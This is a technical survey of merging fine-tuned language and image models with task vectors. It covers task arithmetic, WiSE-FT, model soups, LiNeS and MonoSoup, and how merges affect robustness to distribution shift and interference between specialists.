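# Merging fine-tuned language models with sparsified task vectors: pruning large updates and robustness to distribution shift

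## Fine-tuned checkpoints, task vectors and distribution shift

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. It requires no further training and often no data, and the merged network is the same size as each original and takes the same compute to run. People mostly merge networks that began as copies of the same model. For example, a team might train one copy of a language model on mathematics and another on medical questions, and then want one model that can do both.

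Many merging methods discard some of each fine-tuned model's weight changes before combining the rest, but researchers disagree about which changes to discard. Some methods keep only the largest changes, on the view that these account for most of the new skill. Others remove the largest changes, treating them as outliers that damage the merged model. Much of the direct evidence on how merged models handle data unlike their training data comes from image models.

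### Why the checkpoints must share a base model

Pretraining fits a network to a very large, general body of data, such as web text or captioned images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. The base model is the pretrained model that all the merged checkpoints come from, and a specialist is a checkpoint fine-tuned from it on one task or domain. The base model may itself have already been fine-tuned. For example, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) starts from versions of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions.

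Merging combines weights position by position, so a given weight must play the same role in every checkpoint. This isn't guaranteed for networks with separate origins. In a small network, for example, hidden unit 1 might respond to negation and hidden unit 2 to numbers. Swapping the two units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, doesn't change the function the network computes. But averaging the original with the swapped version produces two units that each respond half to negation and half to numbers. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count (n!)^L such equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Nothing steers two networks that start from different random weights toward the same arrangement. Fine-tuning from a common base largely avoids the problem, because pretraining has already determined what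 each unit does.

Experiments on image models fit this account. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights lay close together in the same "basin", a connected region of weights where the loss (the error that training minimises) stays low. Networks trained from random weights lay further apart, in different basins.

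Distance matters because it limits how much an average can lose. For two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, Song and Zheng give the bound

loss(average) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (C/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where C caps how sharply the slope of the loss can change. Specialists from one base tend to be close, which makes the right-hand side small. But the bound applies to one loss at a time. If θ₁ is a mathematics specialist and θ₂ a medical one, then loss(θ₂) on mathematics may be high, and the average can be much worse at mathematics than θ₁ without breaking the bound. A shared base makes merging possible; it does not ensure that the skills survive.

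*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that nearly all current merging methods also assume that the models share an architecture and weight layout, and often a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces for the model.

### Task vectors and the merging coefficient

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the field its basic object. A task vector is the specialist's weights minus the base model's weights:

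τ = θ_specialist − θ_base

A task vector has one entry per weight. Each entry, called an update, is the change fine-tuning made to that weight. Adding the whole vector to the base model recovers the fine-tuned model exactly.

One of their experiments on a language model shows that a task vector's effect on behaviour depends on its direction. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with only a slight loss of fluency (perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9). Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the toxic share at 4.8%.

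Merging uses addition instead. Task arithmetic sums the task vectors of K specialists, multiplies the sum by a merging coefficient λ, and adds the result to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K)

With λ = 1/K, the formula becomes θ_base + (1/K)(θ₁ + … + θ_K) − θ_base. The base cancels, leaving the plain average of the specialists' weights. With λ = 1, the formula adds the unscaled sum of the task vectors to the base.

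An invented example with ten weights and two specialists, A and B, makes the difference concrete.

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| B | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.22 | −0.01 | 0.35 | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum (λ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.92 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
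| Average (λ = ½) | 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.015 | 0.095 | 0.165 | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.46 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

At weight 2, the specialists' changes are similar, so the full sum moves the weight almost twice as far as either specialist did, while the average moves it about the right distance. At weight 5, only B made a sizeable change, which the sum nearly preserves and the average cuts to less than half. Neither coefficient therefore suits every weight. At weights 3 and 7, the specialists' changes have opposite signs and nearly cancel under either coefficient. This is one possible source of interference, the loss in one specialist's performance when another's task vector is added to the merge.

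Each vector also has one update much larger in absolute size than the rest, 0.90 at weight 1 for A and −0.80 at weight 8 for B. If the cut-off is the largest tenth of each vector by absolute size, these are the extreme updates, which some methods protect and others delete. A's exact zero at weight 10 is also realistic. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) fine-tuned a small text encoder that answers multiple-choice questions and found 16% of its weights unchanged to the last bit, because half-precision storage had rounded the small updates away.

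The best coefficient usually has to be found by trial. Ilharco and colleagues used a single coefficient to scale the whole sum of task vectors, and tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on validation data. For CLIP, a family of image models trained on captioned pictures, values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. Averaging eight fine-tuned models is equivalent to using a coefficient of 0.125, so a coefficient of 0.3 moves the base model's weights 2.4 times as far.

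That extra distance can lower general accuracy. Khan and colleagues merged four specialists of their text encoder, measuring each one's changes from a plain fine-tune of the base rather than from the base itself. Averaging those changes kept 52% of the specialists' gains and raised general accuracy by 1.7 points over the plain fine-tune. Adding them in full kept 42% and lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points. The uncertainty ranges for the gains overlap widely (38 to 64% for the average, 3 to 63% for the sum), so only the difference in general accuracy is clear.

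Coefficients from different papers are not always comparable. Hitit and colleagues report λ = 1 for task arithmetic, but their software first divides the sum of the task vectors by the specialists' total weight. Their λ = 1 therefore gives the average and should not count as evidence about the full sum.

### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In-distribution data come from the same tasks and sources as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from the fine-tuning data, but researchers use the term for at least three situations.

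In one kind of distribution shift, the task stays the same but the source of the text changes. Ilharco and colleagues trained T5, a text-to-text language model, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on Yelp reviews. The smallest T5 scored 88.6%, compared with 91.1% for the same model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. For the largest T5 they tested, the gap was half a percentage point.

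Held-out tasks are tasks that no specialist was trained on. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 language models on eight task categories, including summarisation and sentiment analysis. They then tested the merged models on four other categories, including coreference resolution (working out who or what a pronoun refers to). In *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with CLIP, using eight image datasets for the specialists and thirteen others for out-of-distribution (OOD) testing.

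The thirteen held-out tasks vary in how similar they are to the training data. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and two of the eight specialists were fine-tuned to recognize digits. Task arithmetic raised accuracy on EMNIST from the base model's 17.2% to 28.5%, but it cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, from 64.2% to 41.9%. An average over all thirteen tasks combines these opposite results.

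The last meaning is whether the base model's general abilities survive fine-tuning and merging. Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as a control. The small CLIP model ViT-B/32 scored 63.4% on it before fine-tuning, and the eight specialists fine-tuned from it averaged 48.2%. The larger ViT-L/14 fell only from 75.5% to 72.6%. For language models, Hitit and colleagues use the average score on sixteen standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense.

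The boundary between held-out tasks and general abilities is not sharp. Ilharco and colleagues use ImageNet as a control, while Zhang and colleagues include it among their thirteen OOD datasets. Shifted inputs are easier to distinguish from either, since a method that handles Yelp reviews well after training on Amazon reviews may still not improve coreference resolution. Held-out test items are another separate category. Khan and colleagues test each skill on new questions of the kind its specialist trained on, which they rightly call "in-family".

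### Two measures and their blind spots

Tasks differ in difficulty, so a plain average of raw accuracies is hard to interpret. Normalised accuracy divides the merged model's accuracy on a task by that of the specialist, the model fine-tuned on that task. A value of 1 means the merged model matches the specialist. Ilharco and colleagues report an average of 0.989 for merges of two CLIP specialists, and 0.912 for their best merge of all eight.

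The base model already scores above zero, so zero is not the natural floor of this scale. Zhang and colleagues' figures for CLIP ViT-B/32 show how much this matters. The in-distribution column covers the eight fine-tuning tasks, and the OOD column covers the thirteen held-out datasets.

| Model | In-distribution (%) | OOD (%) | H-score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.0 | 61.5 | 53.9 |
| Specialists | 90.5 | 49.7 | 64.2 |
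| Average of the eight (λ = 0.125) | 65.8 | 61.3 | 63.5 |
| Task arithmetic (λ = 0.3) | 69.1 | 51.3 | 58.9 |

Task arithmetic averages 69.1 against the specialists' 90.5, a normalised accuracy of about 0.76. The base model would already get 0.53. Task arithmetic kept only half of the improvement from base to specialist, 21.1 points out of 42.5. The percentages from Khan and colleagues are also shares of an improvement, but measured from their plain fine-tune instead of the base. They make the same model look worse than normalised accuracy does.

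Yadav and colleagues use the name "normalised performance" for two different ratios. On the specialists' own tasks, they divide the merged model's score by the specialist's, so a value of 1 means full retention. On held-out tasks, they divide by the base model's score, so a value of 1 means no change from the base. A weak base model can easily inflate the held-out ratio, and they partly attribute a gain of about 30% for their largest plain PaLM-2 models to this.

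The H-score, which Zhang and colleagues use, is the harmonic mean of in-distribution and OOD accuracy:

H = 2 · ID · OOD / (ID + OOD)

For task arithmetic, the H-score is 2 × 69.1 × 51.3 / 120.4 = 58.9. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot score well if it fails on either side. The H-score can still hide a loss, since task arithmetic scores five points higher than the base model on it but ten points lower on the held-out datasets. Assessing robustness therefore requires looking at the OOD column separately.

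### What to compare a merged model with

On the held-out datasets, task arithmetic scores 51.3%, which is better than the specialists' 49.7% but much worse than the base model's 61.5%. Whether merging "improved robustness" therefore depends on whether it is compared with the specialists or the base model.

The base model is the right baseline for judging whether fine-tuning and merging together helped. It is often hard to beat on held-out tasks and general abilities because fine-tuning has not degraded it.

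Without merging, a user would deploy a single specialist, but Zhang and colleagues evaluate the specialists in two different ways. On the fine-tuning tasks, they test each specialist only on its own task, so the 90.5% combines results from eight models, and a user would have to know which one to call. On the held-out datasets, they test every specialist on every dataset and average the results. The specialists' H-score of 64.2 combines these two figures, and no single model achieved it.

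For each base model, Hitit and colleagues compare every merge with the specialist checkpoint that has the highest average score across all their benchmarks. This is a stricter standard than the average specialist, since a merge can beat the average specialist and still be a worse choice than keeping the best one.

Joint training fine-tunes one model on all the specialists' data at once. It requires access to all of that data and a new training run whenever someone adds a task, which merging is meant to avoid. It usually outperforms merging in-distribution. For CLIP, Ilharco and colleagues measured a normalised accuracy of 0.994 for joint training against 0.912 for the best merge. In the text encoder of Khan and colleagues, two jointly trained models achieved 120% and 116% of the specialists' gains. But merging can do better on tasks that neither approach trained on. Yadav and colleagues found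 this for merges of more than six instruction-tuned PaLM-2 specialists at 24 billion parameters and above.

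## Why averaging weights can help on shifted data

Fine-tuning often makes a model better at the task it is trained on and worse at slightly different versions of that task. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP image model, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted sets of images showing the same kinds of object: a re-collected test set (ImageNet-V2), paintings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet Sketch), varied scenes (ObjectNet), and photographs that an older network had misclassified (ImageNet-A). Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. Accuracy rose by six points on ImageNet-V2, which closely reproduces the original test set, but fell by twelve on ImageNet-A.

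When a smaller CLIP model was fine-tuned with two different learning rates, accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted data. A developer who looks only at ImageNet accuracy would miss the larger difference.

The loss seems to come from changes to features the base model had learned. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, compared the internal features of fine-tuned CLIP models with those of the base model on ImageNet-A, using a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match. In a fine-tuned model with poor accuracy on shifted data, similarity fell from about 0.97 in the first layers to 0.67 in the last. In one with good accuracy on shifted data, similarity was still 0.92 in the last layer.

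Results for language models are less consistent. In *LM-Cocktail*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-chat 7B separately on nine tasks and tested each resulting model on 29 others. Four of the nine models did worse than the base model on these held-out tasks. Training on news topics, for example, cut the average score from 46.8 to 38.6. The other five did better, including one trained on question answering, whose average rose from 48.2 to 52.2.

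### Going part of the way back to the base

The simplest repair is to undo some of the fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues called their version WiSE-FT. It takes a weighted average of the base model and one specialist:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_specialist = θ_base + λτ

This is a merge with only one task vector. Setting λ = 0 gives the base, λ = 1 gives the specialist, and λ = 0.5 halves every update, large or small.

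On a plot of ImageNet accuracy against shifted accuracy, moving λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve well above the straight line between the two models, as the figures for ViT-L/14 show. A simple trade-off between the models' accuracies would give the straight line, and a user could reach any point on it without merging, by picking one of the two models at random for each image.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
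|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Specialist | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Random choice between the two | 81.4 | 71.0 |
| WiSE-FT, λ = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The halfway model (λ = 0.5) beats both of the models it averages on both measures. Its gain on ImageNet itself is small, but it means that full-strength fine-tuning had moved the weights too far even for its own data. On six further shifted image sets, including satellite photographs from new regions and video frames, the halfway model beat the fine-tuned model by between 1.7 and 23.2 points, while losing at most 0.3 points on the original data.

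Part of the benefit is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. The output is then linear in the changed weights, so averaging the weights is exactly equivalent to averaging the two models' outputs. In that setting, Wortsman and colleagues found that the specialist gave more confident outputs on ImageNet and the base gave more confident outputs on the shifted sets. When the two models disagree, the average therefore tends to follow the one that is better on that kind of data. When all layers are fine-tuned, the equivalence is only approximate, and Wortsman and colleagues left the exact shape of the curve as an open question.

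WiSE-FT needs a base model that can already attempt the task before fine-tuning. CLIP can, because it classifies an image by matching it to a caption. Interpolation helped even on the satellite and wildlife sets, where CLIP initially scored below 30%, so the base model doesn't have to be good at the task.

Using a single coefficient also leaves a lot of accuracy unused. In *DaWin* (Oh et al., 2024), which used the smaller ViT-B/32, WiSE-FT averaged 51.0% on the five shifted sets. Choosing the best λ for each set would have raised the average to 55.0%, and weighting the two models separately for each image would have raised it to 60.6%. Both figures show the room for improvement, but users couldn't reach them this way because the choices rely on the test labels. DaWin's practical version replaces the labels with each model's uncertainty about the image. It has to keep both models available,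 so it is less simple than a single merged network.

Xiao and colleagues tried the same halfway average on their nine Llama specialists. The merged model's average score on held-out tasks was higher than the specialist's in all nine cases and higher than the base model's in seven. Merging also improved the score on the specialist's own task in seven cases. The exceptions were SQuAD, where the score fell by 1.1 points, and MRPC, a paraphrase test, where it fell from 85.8 to 73.8. The MRPC merge scored 39.6 on held-out tasks, well below the base model's 47.1. So λ = 0.5 is a reasonable first guess for a language model, but it needs checking on each task.

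### Averaging several fine-tunes of one task

WiSE-FT needs only one specialist, but developers often train dozens for the same task with different settings and keep only the best. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averages these models instead of discarding the rest. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the model that has the best validation accuracy, tries the others in descending order of accuracy, and keeps each one only if adding it doesn't lower the averaged model's validation accuracy.

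They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times, varying the learning rate, training length, data augmentation and other settings.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Uniform soup of 72 | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup (kept 5) | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble, averaging the outputs of all models | 81.2 | 50.8 |

The greedy soup improved accuracy more on the shifted sets than on ImageNet, even though it selects models using only ImageNet data. The ensemble is about as accurate but must run every model on every image.

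In the first tests on language models, the same team made a greedy soup from 32 fine-tunes of BERT, a small text encoder, for each of four classification tasks. Two soups matched the best single model, and the other two beat it by only 0.5 and 0.7 points. These scores are in-distribution, so they don't measure performance on shifted text.

### What the average cancels

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explained the larger gains on shifted data by splitting the error of an averaged model into four parts. They start from M training runs on the same task that differ in things like data order and learning rate. For squared error on the shifted data, the expected error of the averaged model is

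E[ bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance ] + O(Δ²)

- Bias is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible runs. Every run shares it.
- Variance is how much a single run's prediction scatters around that average.
- Covariance is how far two runs err in the same direction on the same input.
- The last term, locality, grows with the squared distance Δ between the models' weights and their average.

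The derivation has two steps. If the models are close together, averaging their weights gives nearly the same output as averaging their outputs, with an error of order Δ². The first three terms then follow from an older result for ensembles.

Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.4. Averaging ten runs reduces the sum of the two middle terms from 1 to 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46, and the sum cannot fall below 0.4 however many runs are averaged. If all runs made identical predictions, the covariance would equal the variance and averaging would not reduce the sum at all.

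This explains why averaging helps with some distribution shifts but not others. When the inputs change, the training data constrain the predictions less, so separate runs disagree more and averaging can remove more variance. Ramé and colleagues prove this for an idealised, very wide network, where the variance rises with a measure of the distance between training and test inputs. When the relation between inputs and labels changes, the error is mostly bias, which averaging does not reduce. In their example of coloured digits, colour predicts one label during training and the opposite label at test time, so every run learns the same misleading cue and the averaged model retains it.

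The experiments used DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections that each cover several styles or sources, such as photographs and clip art. A model trains on all but one source and is tested on the one left out. With a ResNet-50 network, the run with the best validation accuracy out of twenty averaged 65.6% on the test sources. Averaging the weights of all twenty runs raised this to 67.6%, and averaging sixty gave 68.0%. Averaging checkpoints from separate runs also worked better than averaging checkpoints from a single run. This fits the covariance term, because models from separate runs make less similar mistakes.

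The same effect is simpler to see in the weights. We can model each run's task vector as s + n, where s is the change that every run learns and n is independent noise with average squared length ν. Averaging M task vectors keeps s and reduces the noise's average squared length to ν/M, which moves the run-specific part of the weights back toward the base model.

Model Stock (Jang, Yun and Han, 2024) averages the task vectors of two specialists and multiplies the result in each layer by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine similarity of the two task vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). If the two runs have equal signal and equal noise, this factor brings the average as close as possible to s. With c = 0.5, it keeps two thirds of the averaged change.

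### Why the models must share a low-loss region

There is a trade-off between diversity and locality. Runs with very different settings make less similar mistakes, but their weights may end up so far apart that the averaged network no longer behaves like an average of its members. In practice, Ramé and colleagues don't require the weights to be close, only that the models have linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low all along the straight line between two models. The average of two models is the midpoint of that line, so if the loss rises steeply in between, the average has a high loss even when both models are good.

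Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "linear mode connectivity" in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from the same random starting weights, changing only the order of the data. Averaging the two networks' final weights produced a network that did no better than guessing. When the two networks shared the first part of their training, the averaged network kept their accuracy. Pretraining serves as a long shared first part, which is why fine-tuned copies of one base model can usually be averaged without losing accuracy.

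Averaging weights doesn't always help. Wortsman and colleagues found regions of higher error between CLIP models fine-tuned with high learning rates. Those models also scored lower individually, so the greedy soup left them out. In the DomainBed work, extreme training settings, or classifiers that started from different weights, could make the average worse than its members.

### Shrinking the early layers more

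WiSE-FT shrinks every layer by the same factor. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, argued that the early layers hold general features that many tasks need, and that a specialist can do without most of its changes there. Their method multiplies the updates in layer ℓ of L by

λ_ℓ = γ + (1 − γ)(ℓ − 1)/(L − 1)

The factor rises in equal steps from γ in the first layer to 1 in the last. With twelve layers and γ = 0.2, the first layer keeps 20% of its change, the sixth keeps 56%, and the twelfth keeps all of it.

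They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on eight image tasks and tested each specialist on its own task and on the other seven, held-out tasks. Scaling lowered own-task accuracy only from 90.5% to 90.3% and raised held-out accuracy from 38.0% to 48.0%, almost to the base model's 48.3%. Shrinking the late layers instead reduced own-task accuracy much more. The held-out figure is somewhat favourable because they chose each model's γ by weighing performance on its own task against performance on those same seven.

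Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared features and found that those in the late layers drifted furthest from the base. This doesn't contradict the previous finding, because features in a late layer depend on every layer before it, so small early changes can build up into a large difference.

LiNeS can also be combined with the earlier methods. Averaged over 70 CLIP checkpoints, applying LiNeS and then interpolating toward the base model gave a better trade-off curve on ImageNet and its five shifted sets than WiSE-FT alone. LiNeS has since become a standard baseline, including in work on pruning whole layers.

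### Editing a single checkpoint

Model soups need many training runs, but public model collections usually offer one checkpoint per task. In 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues asked whether a suitable edit to a single fine-tuned model could replace the soup.

They first used Model Stock to merge all 2,415 possible pairs of 70 CLIP models from the soup work, and compared each merge with the better of its two members. Many merges were worse on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The pairs that improved on both tended to have well-aligned task vectors. A greedy soup that selected models by cosine similarity, using validation data only to choose the first model, did about as well as a standard greedy soup.

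The earlier soup work reported the opposite pattern, with larger gains for pairs whose task vectors were closer to perpendicular. But it merged by plain averaging and measured the gain over the pair's average accuracy. A merge of a good model and a poor one can easily exceed that average and still be less accurate than the good model, so the two results don't conflict.

The alignment result suggested that a single task vector might also contain parts worth keeping and parts worth shrinking. Their method, MonoSoup, looks for these layer by layer:

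1. Subtract the base weights from the specialist's weights, which gives a matrix W of updates.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which writes W as a sum of simple patterns, or directions, each with a strength σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …
3. Split the list after the first k directions into a strong part and a weak part. One version takes the smallest k that covers 80% of the sum of squared strengths. The automatic version computes k from how evenly the strengths are spread.
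4. Compute two numbers: ρ = (σ_{k+1}/σ₁)², which is large when the strengths fall off slowly, and q = ‖W_weak‖/‖W‖, the relative size of the weak part.
5. Set λ_weak = ρ + (1 − ρ)q and λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak, and add λ_strong · W_strong + λ_weak · W_weak back to the base weights.

If a layer has strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 22. The first two squares make up 91% of that sum, so k = 2. Then ρ = 1/16 and q = √(2/22) ≈ 0.30, which gives λ_weak ≈ 0.35 and λ_strong ≈ 0.65.

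Because the two coefficients always sum to 1, every direction moves back toward the base. If both were 0.5, the method would be WiSE-FT at λ = 0.5. MonoSoup therefore interpolates but shrinks some directions more than others, so WiSE-FT is the natural comparison.

How much of a task vector can be removed without losing much accuracy depends on the fine-tuning. In models specialized for twenty fairly small image tasks, the strongest 5% of directions were enough to keep accuracy close to its original level. In CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, removing weak directions lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, even when the remaining directions held 95% of the squared strength. These results don't transfer directly to sparsification, because each direction spreads over many weights, so removing a weak direction is different from removing a set of small updates.

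#### Image results

MonoSoup raised accuracy on shifted data for all 70 CLIP ViT-B/32 checkpoints. The table shows four of them, with ImageNet accuracy first and average accuracy on the five shifted datasets second.

| Checkpoint | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT | LiNeS | MonoSoup, automatic | MonoSoup, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ImageNet | 80.4 / 48.0 | 78.7 / 49.1 | 80.5 / 49.1 | 80.3 / 48.9 | 80.0 / 50.0 |
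| Worst on ImageNet | 75.0 / 38.6 | 78.0 / 45.8 | 77.3 / 45.0 | 77.4 / 45.2 | 77.8 / 46.5 |
| Best on shifted sets | 78.1 / 50.7 | 78.1 / 51.5 | 78.3 / 51.6 | 78.2 / 50.9 | 78.3 / 51.6 |
| Worst on shifted sets | 76.5 / 36.7 | 77.1 / 45.2 | 78.1 / 41.3 | 78.0 / 42.8 | 78.6 / 44.2 |

The weakest checkpoints gain the most, six to eight points. But WiSE-FT matches or beats the automatic version on the shifted sets in every row. The comparison favored WiSE-FT because it used the λ with the best shifted accuracy, and a user wouldn't know which λ that was. Even so, most of the recovery seems to come from moving toward the base model, and less from choosing the directions.

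On the same models, the greedy soup scored 81.0 on ImageNet and 50.7 on the shifted sets. After editing, only one checkpoint in the table beats the soup on the shifted sets, and it was already the best checkpoint on shifted data. Finding it requires many training runs and labelled shifted data. A developer would normally keep the checkpoint with the best ImageNet accuracy, which still scores below the greedy soup on both measures after editing.

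The single model fared better in a second test, which used two checkpoints whose fine-tuning had started from CLIP's own caption-based classifier. MonoSoup raised their accuracy on shifted data from about 46.8% to 53.1% and 53.2%. WiSE-FT reached 52.5% and 52.6%, and a uniform soup of 48 models reached 52.0%. The soups were still more accurate on ImageNet, with 79.7% for the uniform soup and 80.4% for the greedy one, against 78.9% for the edited models. Averaging the two checkpoints before the edit raised accuracy on shifted data to 53.8%, so a second model still helped.

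The gains were smaller on ConvNeXt, an image network with a different design. The automatic version raised accuracy on shifted data from 55.9% to 56.1%, and the 80% version raised it to 56.7%.

#### Language results

For language, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in three ways on a mixture of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On the shifted data, which were harder or revised mathematics tests, the automatic version beat the fine-tuned models by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The paper also reports gains of 9.2 points on two of the tests, but those are relative to the base model, and most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. LiNeS came within about a point of MonoSoup throughout.

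Another test better fits the idea of repairing damage. A Qwen3-0.6B specialist trained only on English mathematics was tested on school mathematics problems in eight languages. Across the seven non-English languages, the base model averaged 30.7%, the specialist 29.1% and the edited specialist 31.8%. The English scores followed the same pattern, at 45.2%, 40.4% and 47.6% respectively.

Fine-tuning did little damage to general knowledge. It raised the score on humanities questions from 36.7% to 39.8%, and shrinking the task vector raised it again to 41.9%. Scores on a test of everyday common sense barely changed. So shrinking a task vector can help a language model even where fine-tuning caused no forgetting.

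The language comparisons don't include WiSE-FT, and simply halving the update had already helped most of the Llama specialists in LM-Cocktail. These gains therefore can't be attributed to the choice of directions.

The edit helped less after LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that limits the change in each layer to a few directions. Gains on four languages of the mathematics test ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 points. With only eight directions per layer, there are few weak ones to adjust.

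The main reason to edit a single model is that it takes much less compute. MonoSoup takes about three seconds on CLIP ViT-B/32 and 83 seconds on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, while training ten versions of the larger model for a soup would take an estimated 240 GPU-hours. MonoSoup can recover much of a soup's advantage on shifted images from one checkpoint. However, a developer can't tell from one checkpoint which changes another run would have repeated, and the strength of a direction is only a rough proxy for that, so a developer who already has several runs still has a reason to average them.

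### Why this need not carry over to different tasks

All of the soup results average models of the same task, and the four-part formula also assumes a shared task. It requires runs that have the same average prediction and differ only by chance. A mathematics specialist and a medical specialist don't meet this condition because they are trained for different tasks. On a mathematics question, the medical model's error is mostly bias, so including it in the average adds bias to the result.

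Averaging M runs of one task keeps s whole because every task vector contains it. If K specialists' tasks have nothing in common, each useful change appears in only one task vector, and averaging cuts it to 1/K of its size. Multiplying the average by K restores that change, but also brings in every other specialist's change at full strength and the noise from all K runs.

Linear mode connectivity also guarantees little here. Like the bound on an average's loss, it applies to one loss at a time, so loss along the line between two models' weights may stay low on general text but rise steeply on mathematics problems.

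Zhang and colleagues' results for a plain average of eight CLIP specialists fit this account. Averaging undid nearly all of the damage from fine-tuning on held-out datasets, but also more than half of what the specialists had learned on their own tasks.

Merging can help even when the models were fine-tuned on different tasks. Xiao and colleagues merged their nine Llama specialists with the base model and tested the result on MMLU, a set of 57 subject exams that none of the nine had trained on. They gave more weight to models with a lower loss on a few example questions and made the weights sum to 1. The merged model averaged 48.2%, compared with 45.9% for the base and 46.7% for the base with five examples in its prompt. A single model trained jointly on all nine tasks scored 32.9%.

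The merge was therefore much safer than joint training, but its gain over the base was small. Some of that gain may come from the WiSE-FT effect, because weights that sum to 1 shrink every specialist's task vector. The ten-model merges scored much higher on the 29 "other tasks" from the earlier experiment, up to 60.3, but the added specialists had trained on eight of those tasks.

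## How task vectors interfere with one another

Specialists that each work well alone can damage one another in a merge. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CAT Merging*, measure the damage specialist B does to specialist A as the rise in A's loss after adding B's task vector:

loss_A(θ_A + τ_B) − loss_A(θ_A)

Here loss_A is the error on A's own task. A short derivation shows which of B's updates raise loss_A most, and why this depends on more than their size.

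### What B's updates do to A's loss

In a merge, the merging coefficient λ scales both task vectors. Start from θ_base + λτ_A, the base model plus A's scaled vector, and then add λτ_B. To second order, A's loss changes by

λ g·τ_B + ½ λ² τ_Bᵀ H_A τ_B

The gradient g gives how fast A's loss rises as each weight increases. The Hessian matrix H_A gives the curvature, which is how fast those rates change as the weights change. Both describe the loss at the starting point.

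The first term is linear in B's updates and can have either sign. At λ = 1 it nearly vanishes, because training on A's task has brought the slopes close to zero. At a smaller λ the starting point lies partway between the base and A's specialist, so A's loss still slopes down toward the specialist. If the loss is exactly quadratic, g = −(1 − λ) H_A τ_A, and the linear term becomes −λ(1 − λ) τ_Aᵀ H_A τ_B. When the weights act independently, this term lowers A's loss wherever B's update has the same sign as A's and raises it wherever the signs differ. *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) obtains equivalent terms by expanding around A's specialist.

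The second term grows with the square of B's updates, so doubling an update quadruples its contribution. Suppose that every weight in the ten-weight example has a curvature of 1 for A, and that the weights act independently. At λ = 1, the second term is then half the sum of B's squared updates, or 0.46. B's extreme update at weight 8, the largest tenth of its vector, contributes 0.32 of that. That update makes up 41% of B's total absolute change but causes 70% of the harm to A.

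If A's loss is nearly flat in that direction, the same update does little harm. If the curvature at weight 8 is 0.01 instead of 1, the update's contribution falls to 0.003. In a linear layer, for example, each weight multiplies one input feature. If that feature is zero on all of A's examples, B's update can change the weight by any amount without affecting A's outputs on them. But the feature may become active on shifted data, and an extreme update that was harmless in-distribution can then do damage.

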